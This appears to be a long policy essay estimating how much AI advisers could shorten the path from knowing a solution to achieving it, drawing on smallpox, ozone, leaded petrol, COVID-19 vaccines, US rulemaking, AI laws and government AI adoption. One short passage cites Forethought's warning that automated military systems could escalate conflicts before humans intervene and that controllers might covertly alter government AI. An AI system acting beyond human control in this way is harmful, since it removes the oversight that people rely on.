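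An AI that had read what was known about smallpox in 1959 might well have proposed Foege's method before he did. In the late nineteenth century, the English town of Leicester had controlled the disease largely by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, after many residents rejected compulsory vaccination. Scientists also knew that smallpox had no animal host, that nearly every patient developed a visible rash, and that vaccinating people soon after exposure often protected them.

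When health workers in northern India searched villages in the autumn of 1973, they found thousands of smallpox cases that the official reporting system had missed. An AI adviser might have guessed that the official figures were too low, but it could not have known which villages had smallpox until somebody visited them. The searchers also learned which local workers were reliable and which families would hide a patient, and nobody had written this information down.

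Even if health officials had known about the method earlier, they might not have used it earlier. In West and Central Africa, where teams took it up quickly, the last case occurred in 1970. Indian officials knew about it but relied mainly on mass vaccination until 1973, and India's last case came in 1975. Ethiopia did not start a national campaign until 1971. If an AI had described the whole strategy in 1959, WHO would still have lacked the budget until 1966, and some governments would still have had other priorities. The AI's advice would probably have saved some time, but probably much less than the seven years between 1959 and Foege's discovery.

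The ozone treaty also produced surprises. The 1974 calculation covered only reactions between gases, because scientists knew almost nothing about the reactions on stratospheric particles that turned out to cause the Antarctic hole. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* estimates that today's satellites could have detected human damage to the ozone layer by the late 1950s, roughly twenty years before the theory predicted any. Nobody had such satellites then, and a cleverer adviser would have needed the measurements as much as the chemists did.

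A later mistake concerned leaks. The treaty does not restrict ozone-destroying substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators accepted this exception because experts believed that only about 0.5% leaked out and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the typical figure at 3.6% and found that the use had grown by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If nothing changes, they expect the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes to return to its 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066. (WMO's earlier date for these regions refers to the ozone itself.)

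An AI adviser in 1990 might have noticed that the 0.5% estimate covered only well-managed plants. It would have had more trouble predicting the growth in the use of these substances, since factories now use them to make many products that hardly existed then, including replacements for the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Researchers discovered the error by measuring the air and finding more of the substances than the reported leaks could explain. Governments have amended the treaty several times, but they have to agree on each amendment.

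### The four programmes side by side

| Programme | Answer known | Decision | Effect | Longest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines in the US | January 2020 (design), late 2020 (trial results) | May 2020 | First shots in December 2020 | Trials, nearly 9 months |
| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1987 | Recovery expected between about 2040 and 2066 | Natural removal of the gases, several decades |
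| Leaded petrol | 1925 (warning), by the mid-1980s (strong evidence) | 1973 in the US | Last country stopped in 2021 | Getting governments to act, 48 years before the first US limits and 48 after |
| Smallpox | 1950s (vaccine suited to hot countries) | 1959, with a proper budget from 1966 | Last natural case in October 1977 | The campaign, almost 11 years |

The time from answer to effect was eleven months in the fastest programme, but about 92 years for the Antarctic ozone layer and 96 for leaded petrol, so an average of the four would be useless. A planner would do better to compare a new policy with past programmes that had the same kind of slow step. A new vaccine resembles the COVID-19 case only if the government is equally willing to pay early, and a ban that every country has to adopt looks more like leaded petrol. The delay also depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from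 the mid-1980s instead of 1925 shortens it for leaded petrol from 96 years to about 36.

These cases are famous partly because they ended well, so they are a poor guide to how often programmes succeed. WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up the worldwide goal in 1969. In 1988 it set out to eradicate polio by 2000 and missed the date. An estimate based on smallpox alone would put the time needed to eradicate a disease at about eleven years and would leave out the campaigns that failed.

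Even four programmes picked at random would show little about how long a delay can get. If a fifth were drawn at random from the same group, each of the five would be equally likely to be the slowest, so the fifth would have a one in five chance of taking longer than all the others. Comparing these programmes also can't show how much time AI would have saved. Estimating that requires examining what was missing at each point in a single programme, as Shulman does for COVID-19.

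### Could AI advisers have prevented the COVID-19 disaster?

Shulman argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that honest, trusted AI advisers would have prevented the COVID-19 pandemic or greatly reduced the harm it did. His account starts years before the outbreak, when researchers already knew that coronaviruses were dangerous and that another pandemic was likely. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and thinks it would have been worth spending up to $100 billion a year on prevention. That figure is reasonable, since even a 1% annual chance of losing $10 trillion has an expected cost of $100 billion a year. Part of the money would have paid for a worldwide network of sensors and laboratories that could have identified the new virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

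The network lacked materials because governments had not agreed to pay for it, and more knowledge may not have changed their minds. By 2021 every politician had seen what a pandemic could do. The Biden administration's main spending plan originally included about $30 billion to prepare for the next one, but Congress took the money out. An AI could have made the case for prevention more clearly, but few people in Washington were probably still unaware of it.

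Shulman also thinks AI would have helped China's leaders to see past local officials who played down the outbreak to protect their careers. It could have compared scattered reports and warned the leaders how much a pandemic would harm the country and the ruling party. Local officials could have defended an early alarm by saying they had followed the AI's advice. This would have given the leaders know-how and weakened one motive local officials had for hiding the outbreak. But an AI can only compare what somebody has recorded, and an official who can silence a doctor may also be able to keep cases out of the data.

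His argument is more convincing about the failed American test. In early February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, sent out a test that didn't work properly. Shulman says the CDC also prevented everyone else from testing. More precisely, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required other laboratories to get emergency authorisation for their own tests, and it relaxed this rule only on 29 February. The CDC lacked know-how for a few weeks, but German researchers had published a working test in January, so the country as a whole mainly lacked permission to use what others knew. South Korea, which found its first case at about the same time as the United States, had approved a private company's test by 4 February.

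If cases in an epidemic double every three days, they multiply by 128 in three weeks. The president had authority over both agencies and a strong interest in the outcome. A trusted adviser could have told him which rule was blocking testing and how the delay would affect his chances of re-election, and one order might have been enough to remove the obstacle. Contact tracers could hardly work without wider testing, although it would not have stopped the epidemic by itself.

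Shulman would also have spent at least ten times the $13 billion that the US government had committed to vaccines by the end of 2020. He criticises European governments for haggling over prices and estimates that they lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He thinks agreement was missing here too, because politicians feared the embarrassment of paying for a vaccine that failed. Wiblin asked whether even a brilliant adviser could know such things without running experiments. Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, and that those who understood the details were more likely to expect fast vaccines. His answer is fair for this decision, because a buyer that can afford to order every vaccine doesn't need to know which one will work.

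However, a shortage of materials would soon have limited what extra money could do. GAO describes manufacturers competing for the same chemicals, equipment and specialists, so in the short run a larger budget might partly have raised prices. Extra money would have helped more in February than in November, when factories had no time left to expand before the first authorisation, and it would have helped even more before the pandemic.

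Challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus instead of waiting for them to catch it in everyday life, could have produced results sooner. Shulman expects that an AI adviser would have warned the president in advance about slow regulators and disputes over preparing a suitable virus, and that people could have had the vaccine months earlier. But many doctors objected to infecting healthy people with a disease that had no reliable treatment, and researchers lacked a virus grown to the necessary standard. Britain's first COVID-19 challenge study did not infect anyone until March 2021.

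The final large trials of the first two American vaccines started in late July 2020, and the FDA authorised both in December. Skipping those trials would have saved about four and a half months. But a challenge trial on a few dozen healthy young adults can't show how well a vaccine protects the elderly or whether it has uncommon side effects, so regulators would probably still have wanted safety data from thousands of people. Manufacturing would then have become the slowest step, since even by the end of January companies had made enough doses for only a small part of the population. Earlier authorisation would still have saved many lives if the first doses had gone to nursing homes, but it would not have ended the pandemic four months sooner.

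Finally, Shulman thinks AI would have reduced vaccine refusal. He suggests that an assistant built by conservatives would have told sceptical Republicans that refusal was killing a disproportionate number of their own side. This would help people who lacked accurate information and distrusted the officials offering it. But others had heard the advice from someone they trusted and still rejected it. When Donald Trump, whose administration had paid for the vaccines, recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed. One rally is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can stop trusting a messenger who tells them something unwelcome.

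Later in the same interview, Shulman acknowledges that people prefer news that confirms their beliefs, and that some may ask AI to protect those beliefs for them. He expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better. Public understanding could determine whether a future vaccine stops a disease from spreading easily, which GAO notes usually happens once 70 to 90% of people are immune. If a fifth of the population refuses the vaccine, a country might still reach 70%, but it could reach 90% only after many of those people had caught the disease.

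## Getting laws, rules and budgets approved

Operation Warp Speed could start quickly partly because Congress had already approved emergency money for vaccines. Most new programmes in the United States first need a law that creates them, a vote to fund them, and regulations that turn the law's general wording into specific duties. Opponents can then ask a court to strike the regulations down.

### Two votes for one programme

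A bill first goes to a committee of the House or Senate. The committee's chair decides whether to take it up, and most bills get no further. If the committee approves it, the full chamber can vote on it, although in the Senate, ending debate usually takes the votes of 60 of the 100 members. The other chamber must then pass the same text before the president can sign it. Only about 2% of the bills introduced in a recent two-year Congress became law.

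Even then the programme may have no money. In Congress, one set of committees handles authorising a programme, which means creating it and setting its powers, and another handles appropriating money for it. In 1837 the House adopted a rule to keep the two steps separate, because arguments about policy had been delaying money that existing agencies needed. The separation also lets Congress reconsider its spending every year.

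The separation means that a new programme needs more approvals, some of which follow a fixed calendar. The US fiscal year begins on 1 October, but between 1977 and 2025 Congress passed all its regular spending bills on time in only four years. When Congress is late, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's spending, and agencies generally can't use stopgap money to start anything new.

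The United States took 19 months to fund subsidies it had authorised for domestic chip factories. Congress authorised them in a defence law that took effect on 1 January 2021, but that law provided no money. The Senate voted for $52 billion in June 2021, the House passed a very different bill in February 2022, and the two chambers did not agree on a text until that July. President Biden signed it on 9 August 2022. The same law authorised much larger budgets for science but left the money to later votes. For 2024 it authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, but Congress provided only about $9 billion.

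An AI adviser that knew this history might recommend including the funding in the first law. That would remove the need for a separate vote on funding, but it could also lose the votes of members who support a programme's aims but object to its cost.

In an emergency, Congress can create programmes, fund them and speed up their rulemaking in a single law. Senate Republicans introduced the CARES Act, the main American relief law of the pandemic, on 19 March 2020. The Senate passed an expanded version by 96 votes to 0 on 25 March, and on 27 March the House approved it and President Trump signed it. The act created and funded programmes at a cost of about $2.2 trillion. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), it also required the Small Business Administration to write the rules for one of them, the Paycheck Protection Program, without the usual public notice. Small firms could apply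 for loans from 3 April, a week after the signing.

The agency's inspector general later estimated that $64 billion of the programme's loans, about 8% of the total, were potentially fraudulent. But the eight days from bill to law suggest that procedure accounts for very little of the time ordinary legislation takes. The chip subsidies took 19 months because members disagreed about what else should go into the bill, and no procedure required that long.

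### From law to binding rule

Congress usually leaves the details of a law to an agency. The agency drafts a rule, analyses its costs and benefits, publishes the proposal and invites anyone to comment. It must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones before it publishes the final rule. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. For important rules, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews both the proposal and the final rule before the agency publishes them.

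GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 major or otherwise significant rules and found that they took an average of just over four years from the start of work to the final rule. The fastest took about one year and the slowest nearly 14. Rules averaged just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (which regulates financial markets), just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency and seven at the Food and Drug Administration.

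GAO warned that its small sample did not represent all rules, though many people quote its four-year figure as if it did. Public Citizen, a campaign group, later studied rules with large economic effects and found a shorter average, about two and a half years according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Public Citizen started counting when an agency first listed a rule in its published agenda, while GAO used the agencies' own estimates of when work had begun, which could be earlier. Rules were taking longer over time, however. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*, a trade magazine article, reports that rules completed in 2016 had taken 3.8 years, and that one of the researchers feared a president might soon be unable to finish such a rule within one term.

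Rules that go through more steps tend to take longer to approve. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that rules with an additional early round of consultation took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without. This doesn't prove the extra round caused the delay because, as Legal Planet points out, agencies may add it when a rule is already complicated or contentious.

In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), Pahlka used GAO's figure to argue against making agencies consult the public in this way before they use AI. She called a four-year wait a "death sentence" because the technology would be out of date after four months. Her argument would be just as strong if the average were two and a half years.

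Fixed review and comment periods account for only about a sixth of GAO's four-year average. OIRA traditionally has 90 days for each review, which it can extend, according to Capstone's *The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump's Regulatory Ambition*. Agencies commonly allow up to 60 days for comments. Two 90-day reviews and a 60-day comment period add up to about eight months. A major rule then normally has to wait another 60 days before it takes effect.

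Nobody knows exactly what takes up the rest of the time. When GAO asked agencies how much staff time their rules had needed, they had almost no data. Officials mentioned complicated subjects, layers of review, and rules that waited while staff worked on something more urgent. For most of the 16 rules, preparing the proposal took at least as long as turning it into a final rule. One rule, on the information that drug companies give doctors, took 13 years, including about eight before the agency proposed anything.

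AI could relieve much of this if the main shortage is staff. But a rule can also stall because nobody senior cares about it, and then drafting it faster won't get it approved sooner. Even an instruction from Congress may not end the delay. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the Federal Aviation Administration had met Congress's requirements for new rules in no more than half of cases.

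A rule that takes four years to make will also span a presidential election. In 2019 the Department of Labor proposed changes to a visa programme for temporary farm workers, and it announced a final rule in the last days of Trump's first term. The Biden administration withdrew the rule before its official publication and issued another in 2022. Hall Approved's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2025* describes a dispute over the withdrawn rule's legal status that was still in court six years after the original proposal.

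Agencies can skip the proposal if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. GAO counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Of those it reviewed, agencies had issued 128 without a proposal, including 55 in response to COVID-19. Agencies nearly always asked for comments afterwards, but were less likely to estimate the economic effects of the COVID-19 rules. An AI adviser working to a deadline would certainly look for this exception, but the agency's lawyers would have to persuade a court that the emergency was real.

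### Delays written into AI laws

Legislators often deliberately set a later start date for a law's main duties. Recent AI laws do this even though AI changes unusually fast.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The act came into force in August 2024. Developers of these models had duties under it from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. Since then, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026), it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers.

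The act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. The postponement itself needs the approval of the Parliament and the member states.

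U.S. states can often act sooner than Congress. In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers of advanced AI. The audits start only in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Waiting gives auditors time to develop methods and train staff, and a later date can also win over legislators who would otherwise vote no. But it means that an estimate ending when the governor signs the law will be too short by a year or more.

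The White House acted faster by using voluntary commitments, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration calls all AI "super intelligence"). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

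| Measure | Adopted | Main check on developers starts | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Commission's enforcement powers, August 2026 | 2 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Yearly independent audits, 2028 | At least 17 months |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Outside auditors, end of December 2026 | 3 months |

The accord is quick because it needed no vote in Congress and no public comment. In return, the government gave up most of its power to enforce it. The government can't fine a company just for breaking a voluntary promise, companies that did not sign have promised nothing, and the next president can drop the whole arrangement. The deadlines are also in an odd order, with minimum standards for the companies' internal controls due on 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to hire the auditors. The accord makes most sense as a stopgap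 while Congress works on a law, and it would do harm if it persuaded Congress that no law was necessary.

A binding law with an early deadline can fail too. In 2023 California's legislature ordered a list of all high-risk automated systems that state agencies were using, with a first report due by January 2025. According to *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026), the state's technology department emailed agencies twice and then reported that they used no such systems, although one agency had software that scored benefit applicants for likely fraud.

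### What AI has sped up so far

The US Department of Transportation has made the boldest claims about drafting with AI. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's top lawyer wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, because Google's Gemini could produce a draft in 20 minutes. The presenter at a staff demonstration said Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing regulations. One employee noticed that the sample it produced seemed to lack the actual legal text.

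By July the department was also using AI to digest the tens of thousands of comments it receives on complex rules. Its deputy secretary said this was speeding up rulemaking (Smith, 2026, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*). The saving he quantified was in software development, not rulemaking.

GAO's older figures allow a rough estimate of how much time AI could save on rules. The department's officials told GAO they needed about 18 months from the end of the comment period to the final rule. If AI cut drafting to one month, OIRA's first review took three and the comment period took two, a rule would take 24 months, compared with an average of just over three years in GAO's sample. If AI also cut the work after the comment period to one month, and a second review took three months, the total would fall to ten months. This assumes that officials make every decision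 as soon as the papers are ready.

Agencies also use AI to look for rules they could repeal. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). After finding an obsolete rule, an agency normally still has to go through notice and comment to repeal it, just as it would to make a new one.

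Drafting rules faster with AI could lengthen the court stage. Federal law requires agencies to base their rules on reasoned decisions, and an agency may struggle to explain a decision it left to a language model. Former officials warn that judges may overturn such rules, as Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, describes the extreme case, in which a model chooses what to regulate, writes the justification and rebuts the public's comments, and officials approve the result without scrutiny.

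If AI saves one year on a rule and a loss in court adds four, the faster method saves time on average as long as it raises the chance of losing by less than 25 percentage points. An honest and very capable AI might lower that chance, since it could answer every public comment properly and record the reasons for each choice. Officials would still have to read enough of its work to make the decision themselves.

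The best measurements come from Britain. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales for the government, received more than 50,000 responses when it invited evidence from 27 February to 23 April 2025. Consult, a government-built AI tool, sorted them by theme in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. This work would otherwise take weeks, according to *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (Horton, 2025).

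The tool also seems to be accurate, though one figure in the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* makes it look better than it is. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, but matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. The F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing labels and has a maximum of 1, is a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

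The government announced in July 2025 that it would abolish Ofwat, the water industry's financial regulator. Abolishing it requires an act of Parliament. In early November 2026 a committee of MPs was still waiting for ministers to introduce the bill, according to the EFRA Committee's *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026). On 2 December the opposition Liberal Democrats called on the environment secretary to resign if the bill did not appear by the end of the year. Consult had probably saved weeks, but by then more than 19 months had passed since the call for evidence closed.

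The same MPs want the new system of regulation in place by 2030. The environment department has suggested that it could go faster if Parliament gave ministers the power to change the relevant laws themselves. In the EFRA Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the MPs reply that any such powers must be clearly and narrowly defined. As in the White House accord, going faster would mean less scrutiny.

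Spreading a successful tool also takes time. The UK government first tested Consult on a live consultation in February 2025. It reports that the tool had supported 38 consultations in ten departments by 2026, and plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027. In July 2026 departments were joining a waiting list because demand exceeded capacity.

### Can AI get a law passed?

Speaking about New Jersey's 7,119 pages of unemployment insurance rules, Pahlka told ChinaTalk that AI "can rewrite the law, but it cannot get that law passed."

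Different pages need different kinds of approval. An agency can usually withdraw its own memos and guidance, but it has to follow a formal procedure to change a regulation, and only legislators can change a statute. Some requirements come from the federal government, which oversees the states' programmes. AI could sort the pages by who can delete them, so the agency could start at once on those it controls.

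Her interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that about 80% of such rules could be cut before anyone reached a real disagreement about values. For the rest, he imagined an AI that reduced thousands of pages to ten questions for legislators, such as whether parents should get priority. Pahlka liked the figure but did not endorse it, and warned that some people benefit even from the rules in that 80%. She was more enthusiastic about using AI to test whether rules serve their purpose. For example, officials work hard to check why each applicant left their last job, but perhaps nobody has asked whether this helps applicants find a new one.

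The strongest reply to Pahlka is that AI could also help pass laws. Legislators have to find a bill that a majority prefers to doing nothing, and they may miss one because there are too many possible combinations of provisions to consider. An AI could search far more of these combinations and ask each member privately what they would accept.

Trials of AI mediation give this some support. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) asked small groups of people in Britain for their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, then revised them after members criticised them. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

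Argyle and colleagues (2023) got a more limited result in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*. They had pairs of Americans who disagreed about gun control talk online, and an AI suggested more considerate ways to phrase some of their messages. People whose partners had this help rated the conversations more highly, but participants' views on gun policy did not systematically change.

The participants in these trials had nothing to lose by agreeing, but a legislator who accepts a compromise may lose a donor, a committee seat or the next election, and the people who would punish them are not taking part in the mediation. No trial has yet shown that AI mediation makes a legislature pass a contested law sooner.

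In the spring of 2022, House and Senate negotiators had to reconcile two enormous bills that both contained the same $52 billion in chip subsidies. An AI mediator that could compare every clause and propose trades might have saved them months. Then, at the end of June, the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, threatened to block the bill unless Democrats gave up a separate package on taxes, energy and health care. He didn't need a better explanation of chip policy, because he was using a bill his own side wanted as leverage to stop one it didn't. An AI could have assessed how serious the threat was, but Democrats would still have had to choose between the two bills or find a way around him.

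Pahlka also suggests how a quicker process might weaken such tactics. Implementation now takes so long, she says, that voters are reacting to what the government did two administrations ago, and politicians face few consequences for harmful policies. If AI shortened drafting and rulemaking enough for people to feel a law's effects before the next election, politicians would risk more by blocking a good one.

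## Giving the work to agencies that can do it

Once a law has passed and the money is available, an agency has to carry it out. State capacity is a government's ability to achieve the goals it sets. It depends on skilled staff, usable data and software, and the ability to hire more staff and buy what an agency can't make itself. An agency that lacks any of these may be unable to follow advice it accepts.

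California's unemployment agency lacked most of them when the pandemic began. Pahlka worked there in the summer of 2020 and found that only a handful of its 5,000 employees understood even individual pieces of its computer systems, and nobody understood how the pieces fitted together. Many people understood the agency's request for bids on a new system, because it had been working on that purchase for eleven years.

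Low pay explains part of the shortage of technical staff. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, nearly all federal technical jobs paid at most $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000. But when the government announced the US Tech Force in December 2025, a program for 1,000 technologists to work in federal agencies for a year or two, more than 35,000 people expressed interest within a month. Pahlka adds that agencies mostly need people who can use existing AI models, and that far more people can do this than can build new models.

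Data can take longer to fix. In December 2018 Congress passed the OPEN Government Data Act, which requires agencies to list their datasets publicly. Agencies were still preparing for deadlines on these lists in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026). AI could do much of the work of describing these datasets, but only after officials give it access.

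### The cascade of rigidity

Pahlka blames much of this weakness on what she calls the cascade of rigidity, in which a flexible rule becomes stricter as it passes down a hierarchy. Her main example is the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), the US law on protecting government computer systems. It gives technical teams a menu of about 300 security measures, called controls, and lets them choose those that suit their project.

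Suppose a team is launching a simple website and chooses 60 of 300 possible security controls. Its supervisor may agree after hearing the reasons. But officials at several higher levels also have to sign, and most have never met the team and lack the expertise to judge its choice. Compliance officers, whose job is to protect the agency, point out that if hackers break in, people will ask why the team skipped 240 controls. Everyone who signs is therefore safer demanding all 300. Completing and checking them adds months, sometimes years, and leaves less time for testing, which would do more to keep hackers out.

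If five officials have to approve the shorter list and each has an 80% chance of agreeing, all five will approve it only 33% of the time. Otherwise the project goes ahead with the full list. Nobody has refused the project, so a planner looking for the cause of the delay would find only ordinary security work.

Hiring rules became rigid in a similar way. Since 1883 Congress has tried to make agencies hire people for their ability instead of their connections. To avoid any suspicion of bias, agencies came to let only personnel staff screen applications, although the law doesn't require this. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a contest to find flaws in the software of the Defense Digital Service, a technical team at the Pentagon. The team encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer saw no connection between the programming tools listed on his CV and the job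 description, and rejected him. When the team intervened, personnel staff advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and apply again. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in, so he needed the kind of connections that the process was meant to make irrelevant.

An AI would have recognised Cable's skills immediately. In August 2026 the government's personnel office told agencies that using AI to help evaluate applicants probably doesn't count as a high-risk use that needs extra checks, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That should help, though a cautious agency might still treat "probably" as a reason to wait.

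When an agency is slow, politicians tend to send it more instructions, and an AI adviser could supply excellent ones. Pahlka argues that more instructions often make things worse, because the agency must also keep obeying every instruction from earlier Congresses and presidents. Suppose an office of ten people spends 60% of its time on reports and approvals. That leaves the equivalent of four people for a project that needs twelve person-years of work, so the project takes three years. An AI then proposes twenty sensible improvements, each taking 5% of one person's time. Together they occupy one person, which leaves three for the project, so it takes four years. The improvements would have to cut the project's work by a quarter to make up for the time they use.

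Instructions can also conflict. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to plan how to advance racial equity. Pahlka cites a study in which 21 of 25 agencies reported serious trouble getting the data they needed, largely because older laws protect privacy and limit the forms agencies can ask people to fill in.

Pahlka recommends asking an agency what is stopping it and then removing the obstacle. When congressional staff asked her how to force one agency to perform better, she suggested looking for constraints to lift. The agency turned out to have almost no freedom over how it spent its money, and the staff agreed that a more flexible fund would help. An AI could do this on a much larger scale by reading every rule that applies to an agency and finding the ones that conflict. Pahlka's evidence comes mostly from cases in her own work, so it shows how the cascade happens better than it shows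 how often. Some of the 300 controls prevent real break-ins, and a team under pressure to launch might skip the wrong ones.

### How much agencies use AI

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI in the inventories that 41 US agencies published for 2025. That is 69% more than in 2024 and about five times as many as in 2023. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of the 2025 total. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, medium-sized ones 48 and small ones five.

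| Agency | Purpose | Uses reported for 2025 | Share of the agency's uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Law enforcement | 170 | 54% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Health and medical services | 166 | 45% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Health and medical services | 89 | 20% |
| Department of Homeland Security | Law enforcement | 86 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | Services and benefits | 17 | 52% |

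These numbers show how widely agencies are trying AI, but they provide very little evidence about its effects. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as uses of AI. Of the projects whose stage was given, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. The inventories also leave out the Department of Defense, which held 1,319 of the government's 1,743 AI contracts in 2026 and 98.9% of their potential value, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) concludes from the contracts that the government is still experimenting with AI.

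The obstacles Brookings found are mostly older than AI. Agencies have advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, but only about 1,600 of the ads mentioned AI skills. Job cuts in early 2025 may have removed some of the newest specialists, because agencies can dismiss recent hires more easily. An agency that wants to survey the people who use its AI tool may wait six to nine months for permission under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Agencies also lacked some of the required information on risk management for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation.

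The Small Business Administration, which ran the Paycheck Protection Program, shows how hard it is to fix such gaps without adding to the cascade. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general called for an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and a better way of classifying high-impact uses. This may be good advice, but following it would give the agency another committee and another document. Pahlka warned in 2024 that agencies' newly appointed chief AI officers were already becoming one more step in approving each purchase.

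Officials have taken up AI faster than their employers have. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. In the seven EU countries, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The British figures were 55% and 36%. The sample came from an online survey platform, so it probably includes too many people who like technology. Even so, the gap suggests that many officials use AI to write their own emails and reports while their organisations' procedures stay the same.

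### Adopting AI too slowly or too fast

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that slow adoption could leave the US government unable to respond to dangers that AI creates. Officials may need AI tools to test advanced models, stop cyberattacks or supervise millions of AI agents. An agency that always uses two-year-old technology falls further behind as progress accelerates.

Forethought also expects power to shift towards companies, or towards whichever part of government adopts AI first. And it thinks delay makes rushed adoption more likely. After a serious hack or terrorist attack, for example, a president might order agencies to automate within weeks, with no experienced staff and no time for tests.

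Adopting AI hastily is also dangerous. Whoever controls the government's AI systems might secretly change how they behave, and automated military systems might escalate a conflict before anyone could intervene. Rival countries might respond by rushing their own programmes. Governments have already done serious harm with much simpler technology, as when automated systems in the Netherlands and Australia wrongly demanded money from people on benefits. Forethought therefore recommends measures that make adoption faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and testing systems before agencies need them. It also wants outside experts to be ready to join the government in an emergency.

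Critics reply that governments fail to regulate AI mainly because they are unwilling to. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, was competently written, but the governor vetoed it. This is a good objection if the aim is to pass a law. It matters less once leaders have accepted the advice, because an agency then has to enforce the law, and inspectors who can't test a model have to take its developer's word for what it can do.

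The critics also fear that officials who depend on AI companies will hesitate to restrict them. A dispute in early 2026 suggests that dependence can cause trouble for both sides. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a step that would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that such dependence moves policy decisions out of Congress and the civil service and into purchasing contracts, where the public has no say. Dependence also puts any programme with a deadline at risk, since an agency that has built its work around one company's model could lose access to it halfway through.

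Forethought's claim that gradual adoption is safer rests on argument more than evidence. The claim seems plausible because an agency can correct mistakes in a small pilot before many people depend on it. But years of harmless pilots could make officials too trusting, as Forethought acknowledges.

### Faster software, older contracts

AI has eased the shortage in software more than any other. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used AI to move about 535,000 lines of its code from one programming language to another in 11 days. He was the only engineer supervising the AI, according to his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one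 engineer did most of this with a team's support and an AI bill of about $120,000. The engineer estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

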